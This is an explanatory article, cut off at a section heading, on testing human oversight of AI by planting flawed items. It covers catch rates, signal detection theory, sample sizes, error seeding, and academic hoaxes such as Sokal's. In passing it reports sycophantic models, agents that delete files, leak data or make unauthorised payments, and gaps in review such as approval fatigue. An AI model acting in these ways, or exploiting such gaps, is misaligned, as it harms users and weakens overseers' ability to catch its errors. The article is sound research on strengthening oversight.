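# Planted Flawed Items as a Test of Human Oversight of AI Outputs

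## What a planted-item test is

A planted-item test measures how well people check work. The tester mixes items with known flaws in with real ones and counts how many of the flawed items the reviewer approves. The test is needed because the approval rate alone doesn't show how many errors a reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 of 100 answers from an AI system. There may have been only two wrong answers, and the reviewer found both. But if 40 were wrong and the reviewer noticed one in twenty, the reviewer would also have rejected two, while approving the other 38. A reviewer who noticed no errors and rejected two correct answers by mistake would have approved 98 as well.

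The difficulty fits into one line. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are bad, *c* the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

share rejected = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

An approval record gives the left-hand side, here 2%, and leaves three unknowns on the right. A longer record only makes the 2% more precise. Planting flawed items measures *c* directly, because the tester knows which items are bad. If the tester slips 20 flawed answers into the pile, the careful reviewer rejects nearly all of them and the careless one rejects about one.

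The catch rate, *c*, is the share of flawed items that evaluators identify or reject. The rest are misses. A catch rate means little alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw, so a tester also plants clean items, which are known to be sound. The share of these that the evaluator rejects is the false-alarm rate, *f* in the formula. A planted item is also called a seed, and a natural error is a flaw that arose in ordinary work. A test is blind if the evaluator does not know which items the tester planted, and declared if the evaluator does. A sting is a covert submission of flawed work meant to expose weak review, as when academic hoaxers send nonsense to journals.

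The 98-in-100 case has a close counterpart in practice. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the prompts in which the agent asks permission to act. Anthropic grants that most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so 97% might be roughly the right approval rate. It still takes the figure as a sign that many users click without reading. There is better evidence for this from paid testers, who stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which is a reason for some caution about them.

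### Who checks AI outputs, and what they decide

Raters score or compare AI outputs. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a developer uses many such choices to train a model or rank finished models. A rater who picks a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one helps teach the model to give users fluent wrong answers more often. In an evaluation, the same mistake makes a model look better than it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that companies can also train models on people's ordinary interactions with an agent. They warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight enters the training data and training reinforces it.

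Professionals who check AI recommendations are in a different position because each of their decisions affects a particular patient, job applicant or defendant. They are overseers, people with the duty and power to approve, correct or stop an AI system's output or action. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as detecting inaccurate outputs, malfunctions and threats to fundamental rights, and responding, for example by overwriting the output or taking manual control. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system well enough, be able to change what it does, be in control of their own actions (which tiredness can impair), and want to do the job properly. A failure of any of these conditions can cause a low catch rate, so the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

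In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hospital where doctors review treatment plans proposed by a tool named DocBot. If DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctors working alone are right in 80%, it is far from obvious that the doctors can identify DocBot's mistakes. They may even spoil correct plans, which a test would detect by including clean items. Patients also tend to trust a plan more once a doctor has signed it, whether or not the review improved it, so a doctor who approves a flawed plan both lets the error through and makes patients more likely to trust it.

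Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, a class that includes systems used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify two obstacles to proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a system. Showing a bias usually takes many data points, and calling a decision biased requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Planted items help with both problems because the tester can plant many of them and knows the right answer to each.

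That holds only where people agree on what counts as a flaw. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% threshold for fairness. The employer's overseer may still judge the process fair, and European discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. This result would make a poor planted item, unlike an invented reference on an applicant's CV, which people would agree is a flaw.

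The third group approves the work of AI agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, running commands and using other software, and a person may have to approve or reject its work at several points. The agent may propose a plan, or show a permission prompt, which asks whether it can take a particular action. When it has finished, it may submit a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that somebody must accept before it takes effect. Approval here triggers actions that the person may be unable to undo. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files silently, leak sensitive data or make unauthorised payments.

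Bad approvals already do damage of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For instance, a request to run a file named setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A tester who planted a harmful command in such a file would learn something about the prompt but very little about the reader's care, because even an attentive reader could not see the command.

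### Flaws that suit the evaluator

A tester who plants only neutral flaws, such as a wrong date or sum, learns how evaluators handle errors they have no stake in. But evaluators often do have a stake, because they hold opinions, have deadlines, and prefer some conclusions to others. A congenial item is one whose conclusion fits the evaluator's beliefs, preferences or interests.

Suppose an AI system summarises a staff survey about a trial of the four-day week. Only 12 of 200 employees answered, too few and too self-selected to support any conclusion about the whole staff. The summary has two versions, one concluding that the shorter week raised productivity and the other that it lowered productivity. These are matched versions, meaning that they are identical except for the feature under test, here the direction of the conclusion. Only the first is congenial to an evaluator who favours the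 four-day week.

The first version goes to 100 supporters of the four-day week and the second to another 100, so that nobody sees both and guesses the purpose. The congeniality effect is the difference in how evaluators treat the same flaw when the conclusion suits them and when it does not. If 70 approve the version with the welcome conclusion and 40 approve the other, the effect is 30 percentage points. However, the first conclusion might be more plausible, in which case everybody would be easier on it. Repeating the test with opponents of the four-day week can settle this, because they should approve the second version more often if evaluators' preferences are causing the gap.

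Such flaws should be tested separately because a person who wants a conclusion to be true has less reason to look for errors in it. A reader who finds the conclusion unwelcome will go back and check the number of replies, but one who welcomes it may not. An organisation that tested only neutral flaws could measure a respectable catch rate and still miss many flaws on questions where its staff all lean the same way. Interests can have the same effect as opinions. A developer who is late with a release would probably rather believe an agent's report that all is well than one that calls for another week of repairs.

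AI systems may also produce more errors of this kind than would occur by chance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on sycophantic models, which endorse what users say and do more often than human judges would. Users nonetheless prefer these models and trust them more. If a model leans toward the answer its user hopes for, some of its natural errors will too.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It is easily confused with congeniality, which concerns the output's conclusion rather than its source and would apply equally to a report from a human colleague. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes automation bias partly to people overlooking signs of error and partly to people considering the machine's judgement better than their own. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias named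 in the AI Act.

When an AI system contradicts the person checking it, automation bias should make the person give way, while attachment to a preferred conclusion should make the person resist. When the system agrees with the person, both favor approval, so the approval alone cannot show which was responsible. A tester can separate them by presenting the same conclusion under an AI label and a human label, or opposite conclusions under the same label. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) tests the two accounts against each other in this way and reports that Dutch police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought.

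### How closely people now review AI agents

Most of the recent evidence on everyday review comes from programming, where AI agents are heavily used and much of the checking is publicly recorded. This evidence suggests review is often cursory or routine, though findings conflict on whether it is getting better or worse.

Some of the evidence is self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because few people like to admit it. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain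 higher privileges.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar accounts from 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they looked at its logs, they skimmed. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts, such as taking the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done or passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer, however, read and approved every line.

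People who do read a prompt may still approve the wrong thing. In one condition of a simulation described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the agents carried out. Researchers and companies use the term "approval fatigue" for when users get so many prompts that they stop examining what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, regard it as a core vulnerability. It also cites measurements by Anthropic showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A count of approvals would therefore miss some of the attention these users pay.

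Public code repositories give firmer but still limited figures on human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or a review by other agents only. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share that no human read is lower by some unknown amount. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written ones had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for code that people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their results change direction depending on defensible choices of method, such as whether to count the developer who launched the agent as an independent reviewer.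 Their trend also shows only whether a review took place, and a reviewer can still miss the fault.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely loosened their oversight out of habit as their workload grew. But they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during those months. If the code improved, an attentive reviewer would also have approved more of it and commented on less of it.

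## What planted items can and cannot estimate

Planted items directly measure a reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. An organisation usually also wants to know how many bad outputs reach users, and whether its reviewers fail to see flaws or notice something doubtful and approve it anyway. Planted items help answer these questions only when combined with other information, or with assumptions that may be false.

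### Catch rates and their margins of error

If a reviewer rejects 60 of 100 flawed items, the observed catch rate is 60%, but another 100 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval allows for this:

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

Here *c* is the observed catch rate and *n* is the number of flawed items. With 60 catches in 100, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The reviewer may therefore be missing anywhere from about 30% to 50% of the flaws. The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many flawed items, or 400.

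The formula fails when a reviewer catches everything. For 20 catches in 20 it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that 20 items are enough to prove the reviewer never misses. A rule of thumb for this case is that after *n* items without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Catching all 20 items is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 15%, and showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of flaws takes about 300 items without a miss.

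The tester also has to decide what counts as a catch, since a reviewer may reject a flawed item for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and give a reason for each decision. Without these reasons, nobody could have told whether a model had found the flaw or rejected the recommendation by luck. In 98% of the catches, the model named the requirement that the recommendation broke.

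### How many bad outputs get through

The share of approved outputs that are flawed depends not only on the reviewer's catch rate but also on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are flawed before review. If 4% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate approves 160 flawed outputs and 9,120 sound ones. About 1.7% of the approved outputs are therefore flawed, not the 40% that the catch rate might suggest.

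- Of the 400 flawed outputs, the reviewer rejects 240 and approves 160.
- Of the 9,600 sound outputs, the reviewer rejects 480 and approves 9,120.

The reviewer approves 9,280 outputs in all, and 160 of them are bad, or 1.7%. With *p* for the base rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

share of approved outputs that are bad = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

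If 20% of the outputs were flawed, the same reviewer would approve 8,400 outputs, of which 800, or 9.5%, would be bad. If 1% were flawed, 0.4% of the approved outputs would be bad. A reviewer's score on planted items can therefore stay the same from one year to the next while users receive several times as many errors, because the AI system got worse. If the system improves, users can receive no more errors than before even though the reviewer has become worse at catching them.

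The base rate has to come from somewhere. One source is the rejection record. The previous section's formula for the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects, call it *r*, had three unknowns. Planted items supply two of them, which leaves

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the reviewer rejects 720 of 10,000 outputs, so *r* is 7.2% and *p* comes out at 2.2/55, or 4%, which is the correct value. In practice, this estimate is unreliable when flaws are rare, because most rejections are then false alarms and a small error in *f* can change the result greatly. A tester who plants 100 clean items and sees five rejections can only place the false-alarm rate between about 2% and 11%. A rate of 2% would give an estimated base rate of 9%, while any rate above 7.2% would give a negative one. Estimating the base rate to within one percentage point this way would take more than 5,000 clean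 items.

Having experts thoroughly check a random sample of real outputs is cheaper, and about 1,500 outputs give the same precision. The clean items also need this checking. If the tester labels unchecked outputs from the AI system as clean, 4% of them will be flawed, and the test will record a false alarm each time the reviewer rightly rejects one.

### Telling flawed work from sound work

Two reviewers can be equally good at telling flawed work from sound work and still have very different catch rates, because one may be more willing to reject work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study judgements from uncertain evidence, separates a reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound work from their willingness to reject.

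The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it looks. Flawed items look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary, so some sound items look worse than some flawed ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects whatever looks more suspicious than that. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed items and one for sound items. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's ability to discriminate, written *d′* ("d-prime"). A tester calculates it from the two rates:

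*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects 84% of flawed items and 16% of clean ones has a *d′* of 2. A reviewer who rejects 50% of flawed items and just over 2% of clean ones also has a *d′* of 2. The second reviewer misses about three times as many flaws but distinguishes flawed items from clean ones equally well.

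The position of the threshold is called the criterion. Its usual symbol is *c*, but since that already stands for the catch rate, it is *k* here:

*k* = −½ × [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)]

A *k* of 0 puts the threshold midway between the two curves. The higher *k* is, the more suspicious an item must look before the reviewer rejects it. In the example, the first reviewer has a *k* of 0 and the second a *k* of 1.

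Both formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens often in short tests, because *z* is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which works out statistics for job tests in which candidates may use AI, recommends adding half a catch to the count and one item to the total, so that 20 catches in 20 become 20.5 in 21. The corrected *d′* is usable but not very informative, because for a perfect score it depends only on the length of the test. A reviewer with a perfect score on 20 flawed and 20 clean items gets a *d′* of about 4, while a perfect score on five of each gives 2.8.

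*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study the people who oversee AI. It argues that oversight can be effective only if it reliably detects errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect the ability to detect errors, the tendency to report them, or both. The paper also extends the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where somebody must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs are flawed. The hiring tool in the previous section invited women at 75% of the men's rate, so approving its output is a miss under the provider's 80% threshold but correct under a more lenient standard. Changing the standard would therefore change the overseer's catch rate and *d′* even if the overseer's behaviour stayed the same.

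*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the framework in two online experiments where participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Benk and Miller (2026) also used it in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, where 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups, but thresholds did. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who worked alone, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower depending on the design. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those who worked alone.

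Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task discriminated better but did not set different thresholds. If that holds for real overseers, hiring more knowledgeable overseers would not make oversight less lenient. Whether it holds is very uncertain, since the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, who each made 20 judgements. A test of that length could also have missed a modest difference in *d′*.

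The study by Chen and colleagues shows that a catch rate can be badly misleading when evaluators ignore false alarms. They attached increasingly detailed accounts of the work behind each recommendation, including claims to have verified it. The five AI models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the model that reacted most strongly went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, so its high catch rate came with rejecting almost everything. Two of the five models hardly changed. The evidence needed to spot each error was always on display, so the near-perfect catch rates are weak evidence of how well the models would catch errors that are harder to see.

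### Leniency toward welcome conclusions

The same distinction matters for congenial items, whose conclusions suit the evaluator. In the following invented example, evaluators judge matched versions of AI-written summaries. They make 168 judgements for each of the four combinations of conclusion and quality.

| Conclusion | Flawed items rejected | Clean items rejected | *d′* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
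| Congenial | 92 of 168 (54.8%) | 8 of 168 (4.8%) | 1.79 | 0.77 |
| Uncongenial | 118 of 168 (70.2%) | 25 of 168 (14.9%) | 1.57 | 0.26 |

Evaluators' catch rate for flaws was 15 percentage points lower when they liked the conclusion, but they also rejected far fewer sound summaries. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told flawed summaries from sound ones, was no lower. The lower catch rate therefore reflects a greater reluctance to reject work whose conclusion they liked, whether or not it was sound. A tester who had planted only flawed items would have seen only the lower catch rate, and might well have concluded that liking a conclusion makes people worse at detecting errors.

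If evaluators had rejected 25 clean items in each row, *d′* on congenial items would have fallen to 1.16. Evaluators would then have been worse at telling good summaries from bad ones when they liked the conclusion. The catch rates are the same in both cases, so only the results on clean items can distinguish them.

In the table, *d′* is 0.22 higher for congenial items than for uncongenial ones, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't prove that people discriminate better on congenial items. It also depends on the assumption of two equally wide bell curves. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate instead gives 50 points for congenial items and 55 for uncongenial ones, which reverses the order, though this difference could also be chance. The evidence for a difference in *k* is much stronger, with an estimate of 0.52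 and an interval from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The 76 flawed summaries that got through do recipients the same harm whether evaluators missed the flaws or noticed them and were lenient. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If evaluators already recognise small samples but approve the summaries anyway, training them to spot small samples will not help much, but requiring the same written reason for approving as for rejecting might.

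Nor is a high threshold always wrong. The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula, here in words:

*β* = (share sound / share flawed) × (stakes on a sound item / stakes on a flawed item)

For each kind of item, sound or flawed, the stakes are the benefit of the correct decision plus the harm of the wrong one. A reviewer should reject an item when what they see is at least *β* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one. In the invented example, evaluators behaved as if *β* were about 4 for congenial items and 1.5 for uncongenial ones. If flaws are equally common in both versions and the task is to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, evaluators can't justify part of that gap by saying that summaries with the congenial conclusion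 are more often right.

The formula also implies that a test with an unrealistically high share of flawed items can overstate the catch rate in ordinary work, even if each planted flaw is realistic. If 4% of outputs are flawed and the stakes on a flawed item are ten times those on a sound one, *β* is 24 × 0.1, or 2.4. In a test where half of the items are flawed, it is 0.1. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who adjusted perfectly would catch 71% of flaws in ordinary work and 98% in the test, but in the test would also reject more than half of the sound items. Real people do not adjust perfectly, but they do tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

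### How many judgements a comparison needs

Comparing two catch rates takes more items than measuring one, because both are uncertain. Testers usually plan for a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ with an average of *c̄*, the number of flawed items needed in each group is

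*n* = [1.96 × √(2*c̄*(1 − *c̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂))]² / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

Telling 70% from 55% takes about 163 judgements per group, which is why the example above has 168. Smaller differences need many more judgements because the difference is squared in the denominator. Telling 70% from 62.5%, half the difference, takes about 623 per group. The tester also needs clean items, about 141 per group to tell a false-alarm rate of 15% from one of 5%.

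These numbers assume that every judgement is independent, as if each came from a different person. Usually, each rater judges many items, and a strict rater is strict on most of them. Ten judgements from one rater therefore contain less information than one judgement from each of ten raters. The tester has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of judgements per rater and *ρ* measures how much alike one rater's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different raters) to 1 (all the same). If each rater makes ten judgements and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and 163 judgements become 310, from 31 raters in each group. If *ρ* is 0.3, the tester needs about 600 judgements from 61 raters. Having a few raters judge more and more items doesn't solve this. With a single rater in each group, the test compares two people, however many items they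 judge.

Repeated judgements can also help if the same raters judge both kinds of item, because a rater's strictness then affects both conditions and cancels out when the tester compares them. With a *ρ* of 0.1, about 147 judgements per condition would be enough, provided that congeniality affects all raters to a similar degree. However, raters who see many summaries slanted in both directions may guess the purpose of the test, even if nobody sees both versions of the same summary.

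Items cause the same difficulty as raters. If 163 people judge a single flawed summary, the result describes that summary, and another might give a very different figure. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 usable judgements on only 19 tasks, so they treated judgements of the same task as a cluster instead of as independent evidence. Benk and Miller used mixed-effects models, which can allow each participant a different baseline. An analysis of planted items should ideally allow different baselines for both raters and items, which works well only if there are a good number of each.

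### Estimating the errors nobody planted

The calculations so far, including the 1.7% figure for bad approvals, assume that reviewers catch natural errors at the same rate as planted flaws. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s with error seeding, a method associated with the computer scientist Harlan Mills. They planted errors in a program, had testers look for errors of any kind, and used the results to estimate how many natural errors the program contained.

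The reasoning resembles that of a biologist who releases tagged fish into a lake and later counts how many tagged ones turn up in the nets. Say the engineers plant 50 errors. The testers find 30 of these, and 24 natural errors besides. They have found 60% of the planted errors, so if they have also found 60% of the natural ones, the program contained 24 / 0.6, or 40, of which 16 remain. In general,

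estimated natural errors = natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

The exact model gives the probability of each possible result. With *S* planted and *N* natural errors, the probability that exactly *s* of the *r* errors found are planted is

C(*S*, *s*) × C(*N*, *r* − *s*) / C(*S* + *N*, *r*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. In the example, 30 of the 54 errors found are planted, and that result is most probable if *N* is about 40. The estimate is fairly rough. The catch rate on 50 planted errors has an interval from about 46% to 72%, which translates into anything from 33 to 52 natural errors, and chance in which natural errors the testers happened to find widens the range further.

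As GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* notes, the formula holds if testers are equally likely to detect planted and natural errors. When they are not, the estimate is wrong in proportion to the difference:

estimated natural errors = true natural errors × (catch rate on natural errors / catch rate on planted errors)

Suppose testers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, perhaps because the planted errors are crude. If they find 24 natural errors, the program contained 80, and 56 remain. If the planted errors are instead harder to catch than the natural ones, and testers still catch 60% of them but 80% of the natural ones, the program contained only 30 natural errors, and six remain. In both cases the testers find 30 planted and 24 natural errors, and the formula gives 40, so they cannot tell from the counts that the estimate is wrong. Planting more errors would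 only make the wrong estimate more precise.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumptions. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before failing. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard, which the researchers took as support for the assumption that the two are about equally difficult. But this result shows only that a tester could plant a set of errors as hard as the natural ones, not that any particular set will match. The study also measured failures of running programs, which may be a poor guide to what a human reader notices.

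Two other assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not all equally hard to find, and planted errors sometimes interfered with natural ones, in a few cases by correcting them. Planted errors can also interfere with natural ones in a review of AI outputs. A tester who changes a figure that was already wrong may happen to correct it. A reviewer may also reject a summary because of the planted error without noticing a natural one. Asking reviewers to mark the flaw, and not just reject the item, at least makes the second problem visible.

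For this reason, *Seeded Faults and Their Locations Design* calls the need for "representative" faults the key issue in fault seeding, and offers a statistical way to choose which kinds of fault to plant. The mix matters because a catch rate is an average. If half of the planted flaws are wrong dates, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half are conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, which they catch 30% of the time, the overall catch rate is 60%. But if four out of five of the AI system's natural errors are bad conclusions and the rest are wrong dates, reviewers catch only 42% of natural errors, and the share of approved outputs that are bad in the earlier example rises from 1.7% to 2.5%. A tester who knows the natural mix can correct for this by weighting the catch rate for each type of error, but cannot correct for types they never thought to plant.

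Planting real errors from past work has its own problems. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) note that real programs with real faults are hard to find, and that the faults are often too few for statistically significant results. Known errors are also a biased selection, because somebody has already caught them. Errors that reviewers found last year, for example, include many that were easy to find and none that everyone missed, so a test using them would tend to overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

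A better check is to measure reviewers' catch rates on both natural and planted errors. If experts thoroughly examine 1,500 outputs that reviewers have already judged, and 4% are flawed, they should find about 60 natural errors. The tester can then compare the share of these that reviewers caught with the catch rate on planted items. With 60 errors, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the comparison can reveal a large difference but not a small one. Testers plant errors because finding many natural ones takes a lot of expert work. To find 400, the experts would have to examine 10,000 outputs.

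Even then, the experts have to be right, because errors that neither they nor the reviewers can recognise will not show up in either catch rate. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that some legal requirements, such as fairness, lack a clear ground truth to test against. They describe studies of whether overseers detect erroneous outputs as a way to prove that oversight works, but warn that such studies need a lot of money and expertise and that results may not carry over from one setting to another.

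Differences between planted items and natural errors affect comparisons less than absolute estimates. If two groups of reviewers judge the same planted items and one catches 15 points more, the difference is real for those items, even if they are easier than natural errors. The same is true of the congeniality effect, where the flaw stays the same and only the conclusion changes. The size of the difference can still depend on how hard the flaws are to find. If everyone catches them or no one does, two groups of very unequal skill will get the same score.

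## Academic stings without a comparison group

Planted items give their firmest results when a tester compares two groups of reviewers or two versions of an item. The best-known tests of academic peer review made few such comparisons, or none. In peer review, journal editors ask other specialists to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Most of the testers counted how many of their papers were accepted and presented the count as evidence about a journal, an academic field or a branch of publishing. In two of the most famous stings, the hoaxers also wrote papers that they expected editors to welcome for political reasons.

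### A physicist's parody in *Social Text*

In 1996 *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, published an article by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, who then announced that it was a parody. Sokal's *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* (1996) describes the submission as an "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment to find out whether a leading journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' political views.

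The article's thesis was that quantum gravity, the still speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, supports progressive politics. Sokal filled it with mistakes that he expected any physics or mathematics student to spot. For example, he traced set theory's axiom of equality, which states that two sets are identical if they have the same elements, to nineteenth-century liberalism. But his sources and quotations were all real, and he reported no experiments.

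Sokal concluded that the editors liked the article because they liked its conclusion, and that parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy. Andrew Ross, co-editor of *Social Text*, explained the decision to publish differently in a statement that Windward (1996) forwarded to a mailing list. The journal did not use outside peer review at the time. Ross recalled that the editors had found the article "a little hokey" and had asked Sokal to cut most of the footnotes and much of the philosophy. Sokal resisted, and they set it aside. They later used it in a special issue on the disputes between scientists and their critics, as an example of how a physicist might approach postmodern philosophy. Ross added that they would have found it unacceptable from a humanities scholar.

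*Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial* objects that parts of this chronology conflicted with letters and e-mails Sokal had kept, and that the explanation, if true, might be more damning than the incident itself. The explanation would also change what the sting showed, because on Ross's account the author's profession mattered more than the flattery. Sokal sent only one article to one journal, so he couldn't separate the effects of profession and flattery. He could have done so with matched versions that put the same nonsense under a literary scholar's name or used it to support conservative politics.

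Sokal later claimed much less, writing in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1998) that "not much can be deduced" from the publication. He thought it proved only that the editors of one marginal journal had neglected their duty by failing to consult a physicist before publishing physics they could not understand. He still believed they had done so because the article flattered their views and came from an ally with convenient credentials, and he could cite an admission about the credentials by Ross's co-editor, Bruce Robbins. That admission is evidence about the editors' motive, whereas the acceptance would have looked the same whatever their motive.

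### Twenty papers on "grievance studies"

In 2017 James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian published a parody that blamed climate change on the "conceptual penis", but it appeared in a low-ranked journal that charged its authors. They later accepted much of the criticism that this revealed more about the journal than about gender studies. For their next project, they and Helen Pluckrose wanted more evidence than a single article could give. They decided to aim for ranked journals, pay no fees, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked. The three reported the project in the online magazine Areo in 2018.

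James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose targeted gender studies, critical race theory, fat studies and other fields they called "grievance studies". They first tested whether respected journals in these fields would publish obvious hoaxes. By November 2017 these crude papers had failed, and the three acknowledged that they had been wrong to expect otherwise.

They then changed their method, starting from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical and looking for real academic literature to support it. They revised papers in response to reviewers' criticism and resubmitted them, or used the comments to improve them for another journal. *Men and Masculinities* rejected their paper on men who visit restaurants with scantily dressed waitresses, but *Sex Roles* later accepted it. For a paper on sex toys, they adopted the term "transhysteria" from a reviewer. Another reviewer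 advised them to remove the statistics from their study of four men who had supposedly watched pornography for a year, because the sample was too small. The second draft of that study largely dropped one of its two hypotheses.

The best-known paper was about dogs. Its fictitious author had supposedly watched dogs mating in the parks of Portland, Oregon, inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 of them, and concluded that dog parks condone rape culture. *Gender, Place and Culture* published it and chose it as one of 12 leading pieces for the journal's 25th anniversary. In the summer of 2018, a Twitter account that exposes weak scholarship drew attention to the paper. Journalists looked into the author and found no credible history of her, and the three ended the project early. In October they reported where all 20 papers stood:

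| Status in October 2018 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accepted and published | 4 |
| Accepted but not yet published | 3 |
| Revised, resubmitted and awaiting a decision | 2 |
| Under first review at the current journal | 1 |
| Back with the authors, with no time to submit again | 4 |
| Abandoned | 6 |

They estimated that journals would eventually have accepted 10 to 12 of the papers. They concluded that there were excellent reasons to doubt the rigour of some scholarship in these fields, where they believed confirmation bias had replaced scepticism, and called on universities to review those fields. They denied that the project proved academia corrupt and said peer review worked extremely well in most fields, though they had not tested it there.

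### One cancer paper for 304 publishers

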